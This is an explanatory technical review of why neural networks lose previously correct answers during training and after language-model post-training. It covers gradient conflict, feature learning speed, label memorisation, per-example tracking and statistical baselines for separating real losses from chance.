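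A study in which the training data changed over time offers indirect support. In *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026) taught networks new classes in stages while rehearsing a small sample of the old ones, with the same number of examples for each old class. The networks still forgot some classes far more than others. In 12% of the stages, the network largely forgot the most affected class but did slightly better on the least affected class than when it first learned that class.

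Tamajo and colleagues then looked for quantities that predict which classes are harmed most. The best single predictor was the mismatch between the gradient from a class's few rehearsal examples and the gradient from its full original training data. A class tended to do badly when the rehearsal examples pushed the weights in a different direction from the full data. They computed these gradients for the last layer only, and they note that a good prediction doesn't establish a cause.

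### Groups that pull in opposite directions

The two-weight example assumes a group whose gradient opposes that of the rest of the data. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) show that real data contain such groups in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using the whole training set for every update, and recorded the loss on each training image. At a given step, they selected the images whose loss had just risen most and those whose loss had just fallen most, then sorted them into groups by eye.

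One pair of groups consisted of images of planes and images of other classes, all against a bright sky. Early in training, a network can detect sky but cannot yet tell a bird from a plane by its shape. Sky usually indicates a plane, and strengthening that association lowers the loss on the planes but raises it by a similar amount on the other images with sky.

At first the network settles near a balance between the two groups. Training then makes the network more sensitive to the features it uses, until a step of the same size overshoots the balance. One update makes "plane" more likely for every image with sky, the next makes it less likely, and the swings grow. To check this, Rosenfeld and Risteski fed the network a plain sky-coloured block and saw its predicted probabilities swing in the same way.

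The swings at first had little visible effect on the overall loss, because the two groups are a small part of the data and images without sky barely react to this change in the weights. The overall loss spiked only when the swings became large. Smaller conflicts were widespread, and at each step the loss rose on about half of all training images.

These swings are temporary. Rosenfeld and Risteski argue that they eventually make the network rely less on sky, which should help it with birds. But the swings make checkpoints harder to compare. The earlier coin-flip model of flicker treats each image separately, whereas here all the images with sky would tend to flip together. A checkpoint saved mid-swing could seem to have lost competence in a whole region that the network recovers a few updates later. With small random batches, the two groups still swung, but less regularly. Nobody knows how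 much of a typical dataset belongs to such groups, since the method finds only the most extreme images and someone has to sort them by eye.

Overshooting is not necessary for conflict. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained language models with 14 million to 472 million weights and followed the loss on individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model predicts. They measured how far the changes cancel:

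***D* = 1 − |sum of the changes| / sum of the sizes of the changes**

*D* is 0 if every token's loss moves the same way and 1 if the rises and falls cancel exactly. Early in training, around when the average loss began to fall much more slowly, *D* rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which means the rises went from undoing a third of the falls to undoing about 90% of them. This added cancellation slowed overall progress by a factor of ten, while a drop in the typical size of the changes slowed it by a factor of only 1.5.

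Mircea and colleagues also checked the first-order formula. After the slowdown, each token's actual change in loss correlated almost perfectly with the formula's prediction. The loss surface became flatter over this period, which is evidence against overshooting as the cause. But they measured losses, and a token's loss can rise without changing the model's first choice, so *D* doesn't measure how many answers the models lost.

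The larger language models had less cancellation after the slowdown, whereas the larger ConvNeXt image classifiers lost more. One possible reason is that the language models were still far from fitting their training text, with final loss values of about 2.8 or more, while large image classifiers lose more because of something that sets in later, such as memorisation.

An experiment with branching training runs tested whether the size of the steps affects which groups benefit. Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, trained a small network to tell cars from trucks until it reached the edge of stability, a state in which training hovers on the verge of overshooting. From that point they continued one run unchanged and halved the learning rate in a copy, which took the copy out of this state for a while. They followed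 four groups of 50 training images each:

- typical images of their class;
- images near the border between the classes;
- images shifted far away from the average of their class;
- typical images with the wrong label.

The network that kept the original learning rate fitted the shifted and mislabelled images faster than the copy trained at a different rate, but it fitted the typical and border images more slowly. Both runs used the same data and had the same weights when they split, so the learning rate caused the difference.

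In the main version, all the shifted images moved along the same line, away from the other class. When Kwag and colleagues instead moved each image the same distance in its own random direction, most of the group's advantage disappeared. To gain at the expense of others, a group had to be unusual, and its images had to pull the weights in a common direction.

This experiment showed slower progress on training images, not lost answers, and it used a small network with the whole training set in every update. The effect also weakened as the number of classes grew. Still, the random-direction test suggests that conflicting gradients will cause regional losses mainly when the affected images share some feature.

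### Features that arrive at different speeds

A network could also lose a correct answer because its initial basis for that answer was incomplete. Stern and colleagues study this with a deep linear network, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so the whole network is equivalent to a single list of weights **w**, however many layers it has. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, the network classifies an input **x** correctly when the margin, *y* (**w** · **x**), is positive.

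First, rotate the data so that the inputs vary most along the first axis, next most along the second, and so on. These axes are the principal components. Each weight then approaches its final value at its own speed. After *n* updates,

***w*ⱼ(*n*) ≈ λⱼⁿ *w*ⱼ(0) + (1 − λⱼⁿ) *w*_opt,ⱼ**,  with λⱼ = 1 − γ *s*ⱼ *L*,

where *w*_opt is the best solution for the training data, γ the learning rate, *L* the number of layers and *s*ⱼ a measure of how strongly the inputs vary along axis *j*. More variation means a smaller λ and faster learning. If the weights in **w** start at zero, the first term drops out and leaves

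***w*ⱼ(*n*) = *w*_opt,ⱼ (1 − λⱼⁿ).**

Suppose there are two features, a fast one with λ = 0.5 and a slow one with λ = 0.9, and the best solution is *w*_opt = (1, 2), so the slow feature ends up with twice the weight of the fast one. For an input with *y***x** = (1, −1), the fast feature points to the right class and the slow one to the wrong class. This might be an image whose colours are typical of its class but whose texture is typical of the other.

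| Updates | Fast weight | Slow weight | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | right |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.37 | right |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.25 | right |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.05 | right |
| 7 | 0.99 | 1.04 | −0.05 | wrong |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.76 | −0.76 | wrong |

The model gets this input right through the sixth update and wrong from the seventh on. For an input with the opposite pattern, *y***x** = (−1, 1), the margin at each update has the opposite sign, so the model gets it wrong through the sixth update and right afterwards. If 3% of the validation set has the first pattern and 8% has the second, accuracy rises by five points at the seventh update, even though the model starts getting every example with the first pattern wrong.

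The model's final weights here are the best available for the data as a whole, and it hasn't memorised anything. It got the input right early in training only because it had not yet given the slow feature its full weight. Some would hesitate to call this forgetting, though the user has still lost a right answer. *Forgetting Is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting as a loss of predictive information during an update, which it separates from accuracy, and proves that a learner using exact Bayesian inference does not forget in this sense. But even such a learner can change a right answer to a wrong one if the new evidence is sound in general but misleading about that case.

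Stern and colleagues' own derivation covers less than this example does. They count a point as forgotten if the network gets it right at initialisation and wrong at the end, but a right answer from random weights is luck and not a competence. They also assume a very small learning rate and drop the higher-order terms, after which the margin changes along a straight line:

margin(*n*) ≈ *y* **w**(0) · **x** − *n*γ*L* Σⱼ (*w*ⱼ(0) − *w*_opt,ⱼ) *y* *s*ⱼ *x*ⱼ.

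The simplified formula gives a straight line, which can fall from positive to negative but can't rise and then fall, as the margin in the table does. So it can't describe an answer that the network learns and later loses, although the full formula can. The simplified formula predicts that the network should forget points soonest when they lie mostly along the leading principal components.

To compare this with real networks, Stern and colleagues built linear classifiers for CIFAR-100 from growing numbers of principal components. They listed the images that some partial classifier got right but the complete one got wrong, and compared these with the images that a deep network had lost. Early in training, about one sixth of the images that the deep network would later lose were also on the linear list. Differences in how fast features are learned, in this simple form, therefore leave about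 five sixths of the losses unexplained. Even the one sixth is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all test images was on the linear list. If that share was also one sixth, the same overlap would be expected by chance. The results were similar when the researchers replaced raw pixels with features that networks had learned.

Another solvable model predicts which groups benefit at each stage of training. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024) analysed a linear classifier trained on a mixture of two groups, each with a slightly different rule linking inputs to labels. If the groups have the same average input, the error at first falls faster for the group whose inputs vary more. In the long run, with a small learning rate, the classifier favours the group with the higher value when its share of the data is multiplied by the standard deviation of its inputs. Suppose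 one group makes up 80% of the data and has a standard deviation of 1, while the other makes up 20% and has a standard deviation of 2. The small group's error initially falls about twice as fast, but the classifier eventually favours the large group, because 0.8 × 1 is greater than 0.2 × 2. If the groups also differ in their average input, the advantage can switch from one group to the other and back again.

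This classifier sees every example only once, so memorisation cannot be the cause. Jain and colleagues found similar crossings in small nonlinear networks trained on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, where they adjusted image brightness to control how much each group's inputs varied. But a crossing shows only that one group has overtaken the other, which can happen while both improve. It is evidence that training favours different groups at different times, which is one component of regional loss.

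### Memorising wrong and odd labels

Networks usually fit consistent patterns before exceptions, and the cross-entropy loss explains much of this order. The further the probability of an example's recorded label is from 1, the harder that example pushes on the weights. Suppose 95 of 100 training images have the right label and 5 have a wrong one. At the start, all of them push about equally hard, so the 95 dominate. Later, the network gives the recorded label a probability of 98% on the correctly labelled images and 1% on the others. The gaps between these probabilities and 1 now add up to 95 × 0.02 = 1.9 for the correctly labelled images and 5 × 0.99 = 4.95 for the others. The 5 mislabelled images would therefore supply most of the push, but their labels pull in different directions and partly cancel. *Mitigating Noisy Supervision Using Synthetic Samples with Soft Labels* (2024) derives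 the same shift from the gradient.

To fit a wrong label, the network has to use some feature that sets that image apart. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", that feature might be the patterned carpet under the cat. The network's prediction for a validation photograph of another cat on a similar carpet then also shifts towards "dog", and becomes wrong if it was only narrowly right before. A correct label on a very unusual image can have the same effect, because the network again has to fit an exception.

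Average accuracy can keep rising because the network is still learning useful patterns from difficult images with correct labels. In Stern and colleagues' runs with added label noise, most of the high-loss training images that the network was fitting during the second rise in test accuracy had correct labels. They conclude that the network was learning difficult but general patterns while also learning irrelevant details of the mislabelled images.

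The damage depends on how far the distortion spreads around each memorised image. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) gives a reason to expect little damage. In a trained language network (BERT), the internal representations of mislabelled examples were often still closer to their true class than to other classes. The paper hypothesises that when 5–10% of labels are wrong, a large network memorises the errors, their gradients fade, and their influence on the boundary between classes becomes negligible. It is plausible that the network memorises the errors and that their gradients fade, but a faded gradient only stops an example from changing the network further and does not undo the changes it already caused.

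A more direct test is to prevent the memorisation and see whether accuracy improves. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) did this with a vision transformer on ImageNet after making 10% of the labels wrong. The method adds an output head that tries to predict random labels, which it can do only if the network memorises images, and penalises the network when the head succeeds. As the penalty grew, the network fitted fewer of the wrong labels, while its accuracy on correctly labelled training images stayed high. Test accuracy peaked at a penalty strength where the network fitted far fewer wrong labels. This supports the idea that memorising errors makes a network lose right answers elsewhere, but average accuracy cannot show whether the network kept answers it would have lost or learned new ones. The penalty may also help in ways unrelated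 to the wrong labels.

In the cars-and-trucks experiment, Kwag and colleagues used squared error for their main result. When they switched to cross-entropy, the more common loss, the gradients of confidently classified images shrank, and the mislabelled images became the only group to benefit from training at the edge of stability. The network learned their wrong labels faster at the higher learning rate.

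Real label errors are often less random than the ones researchers add. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) compared human labelling mistakes in CIFAR-10 with synthetic ones. For each wrong label, it estimated how likely a network was to predict that label with and without the image in its training set. If both probabilities are high, the network has learned the error from other images rather than memorised it. This was more common for human errors than for synthetic ones. When annotators repeat a mistake, a network can learn it as a pattern and may start to get a whole kind of image wrong.

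### Regional and scattered losses

The explanations make different predictions about which examples a network loses and whether a network trained from a different random start would lose them too.

| Cause | Which examples are lost | Same losses in another network? |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting gradients in general | a region if its examples share a feature, otherwise scattered ones | depends on the source of the conflict |
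| Features learned at different speeds | every input where a late feature points the wrong way | mostly yes, because the data set the speeds |
| Memorising isolated wrong or odd labels | scattered inputs that resemble single training examples | less often |
| Learning a repeated label error | the kind of input that annotators got wrong | yes |

A region in the second row consists of the inputs on which the late feature misleads the model, such as images of any subject that have one class's colours and another's texture. It need not match a class or topic that a person would think to check.

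The accuracy profiles described earlier help to separate these causes. Kaplun and colleagues trained each of their 50 CIFAR-10 networks on its own random fifth of the training images. A mislabelled image was in the training sets of only about ten networks, so memorising it could lower a test image's profile by at most about 20 points. A larger fall would require several odd training images near the same test image, a repeated label error, or a feature that misleads all the networks. Differences in how quickly networks learn features seem the most likely explanation for many of these larger falls, since the pretrained networks did not show them when tested against the same labels. Pretraining may have supplied another feature, which networks do not learn from CIFAR-10 alone, that resolves the conflict between the fast and slow features.

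Separately trained networks agree less on errors caused by overfitting, which suggests memorisation instead. The two results are compatible because accuracy profiles leave out correct answers that only one network loses.

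## Following single examples and allowing for chance

A developer cannot tell from accuracy totals whether a model's losses are concentrated in one region of the data, scattered or just noise. Finding out requires a record of how the model answered each validation example throughout training. This record is easy to keep, but it contains many apparent losses that come from lucky guesses, random sampling or chance events in a single training run. Estimating how many of the losses are due to chance is harder.

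### Keeping the record

The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix the validation examples before training starts and give each one a permanent identifier, such as its file name.
2. At every checkpoint, run the model on all of them in exactly the same way, with random crops and other augmentation switched off.
3. For each example, store the model's answer, whether it was right, and how much probability the model gave to the right answer.
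4. Line up the results by identifier, so that each example has a row showing its history from the first checkpoint to the last.

For 10,000 examples and 200 checkpoints, the right-or-wrong entries take up about a quarter of a megabyte.

Step 4 is easy to get wrong. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, kept this kind of record for training images while fine-tuning two networks on retinal scans and photographs of birds. In an earlier version of the study, they matched images between runs by position in the training list. But each run had its own random split of the data, so the fiftieth image in one run was usually not the fiftieth in another. The correlation between runs was 0.14 or less, and they concluded that forgetting was not reproducible. When they matched the same runs by file name, the correlation rose to between 0.35 and 0.53. They now recommend checking that a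 run's correlation with itself is exactly 1, but matching by position would also pass that test unless one of the two copies was shuffled first.

The stored probabilities help separate near-ties from large changes. With two classes, an example counts as lost whether the probability of its right answer falls from 51% to 49% or from 95% to 5%, but the larger fall is much less likely to be due to chance.

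### What the scores count

Toneva and colleagues count each training example's forgetting events, the flips from right to wrong described earlier. Testing every example after every update would take too much computation, so they check an example only when it comes up in a training batch. If the network forgets an example and relearns it between two appearances, they miss the event, so their count is a lower bound. They call an example unforgettable if the network learns it and never gets it wrong again. In CIFAR-10, 31% of the training images were unforgettable in all five of their runs, compared with 92% in MNIST, a much easier collection of handwritten digits.

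A developer can count flips from right to wrong between checkpoints on validation examples in the same way, but the count measures how unstable the model's answers are rather than what the final model has lost. An image that the network classifies correctly for 150 epochs and wrongly for the last 50 has only one forgetting event. An image that flips from right to wrong twenty times has twenty, even if the final model classifies it correctly.

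Second-split forgetting time measures how long a network keeps getting a learned example right while it trains on other data. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) divide the training data at random into two halves. They train a network on one half until it gets every example right, then continue on the other half alone. An example's score is the epoch of this second stage after which the network never gets it right again.

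The score is mainly useful for finding wrong labels. Maini and colleagues found that networks forgot mislabelled examples quickly, forgot examples from rare groups slowly, and did not forget examples that were merely complex. On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels made wrong, the score correctly ranked a random mislabelled image against a random correctly labelled one 94% of the time. Scores based on ordinary training, including the number of forgetting events, did so between 58% and 90% of the time. A wrong label can make an improvement look like a loss, so a developer could use the method to find wrong labels in the validation set, with a separate network that is then discarded.

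The negative flip rate compares an old model with its replacement. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define it as

**negative flip rate = (examples the old model got right and the new model gets wrong) / (all examples).**

If the old model is an earlier checkpoint of the new one, the share of examples that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong is called the forget fraction. The same share can be measured for two separately trained networks. ResNet-152 is far more accurate than AlexNet, a network from 2012, but on about 3% of ImageNet's validation images AlexNet is right and ResNet-152 is wrong.

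A model that makes few errors can have only a few negative flips, so Yan and colleagues also define a relative rate. They divide the negative flip rate by the rate they would expect if the two models' errors were unrelated, which is the old model's accuracy times the new model's error rate. In the worked example, where accuracy rose from 80% to 84%, the expected rate is 0.80 × 0.16 = 12.8%. The actual negative flip rate was 5%, which is 39% of the expected rate.

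| Score | What it counts | Divided by | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting events | one example's flips from right to wrong during a run | nothing | needs the full history |
| Second-split forgetting time | epochs on new data until an example is wrong for good | nothing | needs a second stage of training |
| Forget fraction, negative flip rate | examples right before and wrong after | all examples | 5% |
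| 1 − retention | examples right before and wrong after | examples right before | 6.25% |
| Relative negative flip rate | share of examples right before and wrong after | share expected from unrelated errors | 39% |

### Lucky guesses

A model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If it guesses correctly before further training and incorrectly afterwards, the record shows a loss, although the model never knew the answer. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the *k* options. At accuracy *a*, the share of questions it gets right by luck is then

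*x* = (1 − *a*) / (*k* − 1),

because there are *k* − 1 wrong guesses for every right one. A lucky guess becomes a false loss if the later answer is wrong. Harmon and colleagues use the later model's overall error rate as the chance of that, so

***F*_chance = (1 − *a*_before) / (*k* − 1) × (1 − *a*_after).**

They subtract this from the raw forget fraction and set any negative result to zero.

In their example, accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, with a raw loss of 10%. The formula gives a lucky share of 0.2 / 3 = 6.7%. Multiplying this by an error rate of 0.3 gives 2 points, so the corrected loss is 8%. The paper's text gives about 6%, and Harmon and colleagues repeat that figure in the 2026 conference version.

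The formula probably subtracts too little. The 30% error rate it uses is an average over all the questions, including those the model knows. On a question where the model is still guessing, it is wrong 75% of the time. If everything the model didn't know before stays unknown, lucky guesses alone therefore produce a false loss of 0.067 × 0.75 = 5 points, or (1 − *a*_before) / *k* in general. The two calculations agree when the later model guesses on every question, and the gap between them grows as the model improves. At a later accuracy of 90% on four-option questions, the formula removes only about 13% of these false losses.

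The example also does not fit the guessing model. If accuracy fell by 10 points and the losses were 10%, there were no gains. But the model originally got 20% of the questions wrong, and guessing again would get a quarter of those right, a gain of 5 points. We should therefore see about 15% lost and 5% gained. Subtracting 5 points for luck from the losses leaves 10%. The share of answers the model no longer knows is higher, about 13%, because it would still guess a quarter of those correctly.

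Real models rarely guess evenly among the options. A model that can rule out two of the four will guess correctly more often than the formula predicts. A model with a stable preference for one option will give the same answer both times, so few of its lucky guesses will turn into losses. Measuring how often answers change by chance is safer than assuming a rate, and in the 2026 version Harmon and colleagues advise computing the corrected score over several random seeds.

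### Answers that change when the model does not

A language model usually writes its answer by drawing each token at random from the probabilities it has computed, so it can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the resulting variation in scores prediction noise. Data noise is the variation that comes from having one set of questions rather than another, equally good set. Their variances add up:

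total variance = data variance + prediction variance.

Suppose the model gets question *i* right with probability *p*ᵢ. The prediction variance is the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) over all questions. The same quantity gives the number of false losses. If a developer puts every question to an unchanged model twice, the chance that it is right the first time and wrong the second is *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), so

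**expected false loss = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ).**

A question adds nothing to this average if the model always gets it right or always gets it wrong, and adds the most if the model gets it right half the time.

Wang examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the probabilities tend to follow a regular pattern, with most questions either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Under the fitted curve (a beta distribution with parameters *a* and 1 − *a*, where *a* is the model's accuracy), the expected false loss is *a*(1 − *a*) / 2, which is 8% at 80% accuracy and 10.5% at 70%. A developer who tested an unchanged model with 80% accuracy twice would therefore expect 8% of the questions to go from right to wrong and another 8% to go from wrong to right, leaving accuracy the same.

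The worked example had a forget fraction of 5%. If it had come from a language model with this much noise, the 500 lost examples would not be evidence of forgetting.

Prediction noise depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draws are. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang found that prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2. A model that always picks the most probable token has almost no prediction noise. But a tiny change in its weights can still change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks, so a flip between checkpoints may be meaningless even without random draws. The beta curve fits poorly on multiple-choice tests when a model is close to random guessing.

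Data noise matters when the claim extends beyond the questions in the test. If a model has lost 100 of 200 photographs taken in snow, prediction noise bears on whether it really changed on those 200, and data noise on whether it is worse at snow in general. Testing both checkpoints on the same questions, which statisticians call a paired comparison, removes much of the data noise, because a hard question is usually hard for both. With *N* questions and the gained and lost shares *L* and *F*, the standard error of the change in accuracy is

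√[(*L* + *F* − (*L* − *F*)²) / *N*].

In the worked example this is 0.37 points, compared with 0.54 if the two checkpoints had answered separate sets of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces the noise further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models near 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing, and by 8 points with pairing. Using both pairing and averaging lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points.

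However, these tests only show whether gains outnumber losses. Testing the losses themselves takes a different comparison.

### Identical training runs

An image classifier with fixed weights gives the same answer every time it sees the same image, so it has no prediction noise of this kind. Chance enters during training, through the random starting weights, the order of the images and the random crops. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, measured the effect of this chance by training a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with the same settings, and repeating this for several lengths of training.

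After 64 epochs, the networks averaged 94.42% on the test set, and the best scored 1.4 points higher than the worst. Almost none of this spread reflected a difference in quality. Jordan split the test images into two halves and picked the best quarter of networks on one half. On the other half, those networks were only 0.02 points better than average. He estimates that the networks' accuracy on unlimited new images would have a standard deviation of about 0.03 points.

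The networks differed in which images they got wrong, and their errors on different images were close to independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly, and 60.7% did so for another. If the errors were independent, 21.97% would get both right, and 21.83% did.

Jordan's figures also give the expected rate of false losses between two runs. Let *p*ᵢ now be the share of networks that get image *i* right. If errors are independent, the variance of accuracy on *N* images is the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), divided by *N*. For 10,000 images, Jordan calculates a standard deviation of 0.145 points this way, so the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) must be about 0.021. When two of these networks are compared, on average 2.1% of the images will seem "lost" because the first network gets them right and the second gets them wrong, although neither network is better. These images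 make up nearly two fifths of the second network's errors.

The figure is higher on harder tasks. Yan and colleagues cite two ResNet-152 networks that had the same ImageNet accuracy, 78.3%, but differed on 10.4% of the images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2%. When they trained a ResNet-18 twice, to about 70% accuracy both times, the rate was 6.44%. Two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, still had a rate of 7.77% at about 59% accuracy.

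Flips on this scale are not evidence that longer training destroys competence, because simply starting again with a different seed produces as many.

Repeated runs matter even more for unusual kinds of input. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and estimated that their true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet images but 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes. Among 50 such networks, at least one pair should differ by more than a point on the drawings. Fine-tuning can be much less stable. For the larger version of the language model BERT, the standard deviation on recognising paraphrases was about 2 points. A gap of that size on a small or unusual group of inputs may therefore be due only to the random seed.

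### Comparing losses with repeats

These results suggest a control, which is to calculate the forget fraction expected if the answers at the two checkpoints vary independently. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance, over repeated runs or samples, that the model gets example *i* right at the earlier checkpoint, and *q*ᵢ the chance that it does so at the end. The expected forget fraction is then the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ).

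Now suppose that further training made no example less likely to be right, so *q*ᵢ is at least as large as *p*ᵢ everywhere. Then *p*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ) cannot be larger than *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), the false loss between two repeats of the earlier checkpoint. Nor can it be larger than *q*ᵢ(1 − *q*ᵢ), the false loss between two repeats of the final one. So if no example got worse,

**expected *F* ≤ the smaller of the false loss between repeats at the earlier checkpoint and the false loss between repeats at the end.**

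If the forget fraction is above this limit by more than sampling error, some examples became less likely to be answered correctly. The excess is also a lower bound on the average fall in the chance of a right answer, counting only the examples whose chance fell. This is because subtracting the earlier checkpoint's false loss from the expected forget fraction leaves the average of *p*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ), which can't exceed that average fall. Subtracting the final checkpoint's false loss instead also gives a lower bound.

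The repeats must match the accuracy of the checkpoint they stand in for, because false losses depend on accuracy. Wang's formula gives a language model a false loss of 8% at 80% accuracy and 6.7% at 84%. The limit in the worked example would then be 6.7%, which is above the observed 5%.

A forget fraction below the limit is only weak evidence that the model lost nothing. If many examples are borderline, the limit is high, and the model could fail completely on a small group without pushing the total over it. Two checkpoints from a single run also share most of their training history, so they tend to agree more than separate runs do. A baseline from separate runs therefore sets a conservative limit, and exceeding it is strong evidence of real losses.

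Yan and colleagues' figures show why the baseline is needed. Replacing a ResNet-18 with the more accurate ResNet-50 gave a negative flip rate of 4.89%, but just retraining the ResNet-18 gave a higher rate, 6.44%. The relative rates, which allow for the difference in accuracy, were similar, at 27% and 30%. In another experiment, the old network was trained on 500 of ImageNet's classes and the new one on all 1,000. On images from the original 500 classes, the negative flip rate was 8.05% and the relative rate 42%. The new network had to choose among twice as many labels, and its losses look larger than retraining alone would explain.

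For a language model, the control requires no extra training, because the developer can estimate *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ directly by collecting several answers to each question from both checkpoints. For an image classifier, the developer has to train again with new seeds, which is how the accuracy profiles described earlier separated lasting falls from flicker. If a second run would take too much compute, the developer can estimate the flicker roughly from flips between neighbouring checkpoints of similar accuracy. This will understate the flicker if the learning rate was low at those checkpoints but much higher at the earlier checkpoint in the original comparison.

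Repeated measurements can also identify individual examples on which the model has got worse. Suppose an example is right in all five samples from the earlier checkpoint and wrong in all five from the final one. If its chance of being right never changed, the probability of this result would be at most 1 in 1,024, or fewer than ten examples on average in a validation set of 10,000. A few hundred such examples would be hard to explain as noise.

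Five neighbouring checkpoints are a weaker substitute for five samples, because results on whole groups of images can rise or fall together for a few updates, but averaging over them can still help. Wang compared two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

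### Do different runs forget the same examples?

Repeated training runs tend to forget the same training examples, which would not happen if forgetting were pure chance. Toneva and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with ten different seeds and found an average correlation of 0.89 between runs in the number of forgetting events per image. They also measured how much forgetting chance alone could produce by shuffling the entries of real gradients and applying the results as random updates. These updates caused at most two forgetting events per image, and usually none.

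Daga and Ramu found weaker agreement in fine-tuning. (They mistakenly write that earlier studies, including Toneva and colleagues', did not report what happens when a run is repeated.) They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, DeiT-Small, ten times each on both of their datasets, using the same training images and changing only the seed. They fitted a forgetting rate for each image, ranked the images by that rate in each run, and compared the rankings between runs. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.37 to 0.59 between runs of the same design. Between the two designs, it was 0.30 on the retinal scans and 0.19 on the birds.

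Some images are easier to forget than others, but which ones are forgotten also depends a good deal on the seed and the design. The gap between designs persisted when Daga and Ramu cut all runs to the same number of epochs, though on the bird images the two designs also used different batch sizes. Part of the difference from Toneva and colleagues' 0.89 may come from the measure, because an ordinary correlation gives more weight than a rank correlation to the few images with very many forgetting events. With correlations this modest, one run is a poor basis for a list of fragile examples, and averaging over several is better. In Toneva and colleagues' experiments, the total events over five runs correlated at 0.98 with the totals over five other runs.

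The fitted rates assume that forgetting follows a smooth exponential curve, which is doubtful. Daga and Ramu borrowed the curve from psychologists, who have used it for human memory since the nineteenth century, and found that it did not describe their networks. Between 55% and 77% of the images stayed right once the network had learned them. Only 0.1% to 0.8% went from right to wrong and stayed wrong. Nearly all the others lapsed and recovered, most of them only once. For images with at least one lapse, the fitted curve predicted each image's history no better than that image's own average did, and usually slightly worse. Other steadily falling curves did little better.

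Among the images that lapsed at least once, the chance of a right answer turning wrong was 2% to 5% per epoch, while the chance of a wrong one turning right again was 47% to 70%. An image with rates of 3% and 60% would be wrong in about one epoch in twenty. If the final checkpoint fell in one of those epochs, the image would count as lost, although the network would probably have got it right again an epoch or two later.

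Daga and Ramu tracked training images. Validation examples may recover less often because the network does not train on them. Permanent losses are therefore probably more common on validation data than the 0.1% to 0.8% that Daga and Ramu found, but measuring them requires tracking images outside the training set in the same way.

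## Lost answers in language models after further training

Permanently losing correct answers to validation examples is a practical problem for language models, because developers usually train them in more than one stage. The first stage trains the model to predict the next token in a large collection of text and produces a base model. Any later training is called post-training. It includes supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and each update makes successful attempts more likely. The training data change from stage to stage, so we should expect some forgetting.

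### Models before and after post-training

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 publicly available models with the models they had been trained from. Every model answered multiple-choice questions from 12 standard tests, on subjects including law, history, arithmetic and common sense. The table gives losses and gains as shares of all questions, after the correction for lucky guesses. The correction subtracts the same amount from both, so gains minus losses still equals the change in ordinary accuracy.

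| Further training | Models | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, four sizes | 6.4–8.0% | 4.2–6.2% |
| More pretraining, on maths | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9% | 6.3% |
| Instruction tuning (learning to follow requests) | Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Coder, Llama 3.1 | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ, three DeepSeek-R1 distillations | 5.4–9.3% | 10.0–15.4% |
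| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | s1.1, LIMO | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | seven models | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

The last row has the widest range. OpenThinker2, trained on a broad mix of subjects, lost 2.9%, while two Nemotron models trained only on code lost 14.9% and 17.7%. OpenMath2 lost the most, 28.8% out of a possible 54.5%. Harmon and colleagues list it among models trained from instruction-tuned ones, but its starting scores are those of the base Llama 3.1. They found no single factor that explained the differences.

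Some of these losses are noise. The models' answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and the correction for guessing doesn't remove that random variation. Intellect-2, in the last row, serves as an accidental control because Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training barely changed it. It lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%, so two tests of nearly the same strong 32-billion-weight model differ by a little over one point in each direction. Weaker models answer less consistently and should show more noise. The 2.6% that LIMO lost could therefore be largely noise, but the double-digit losses are too large for that.

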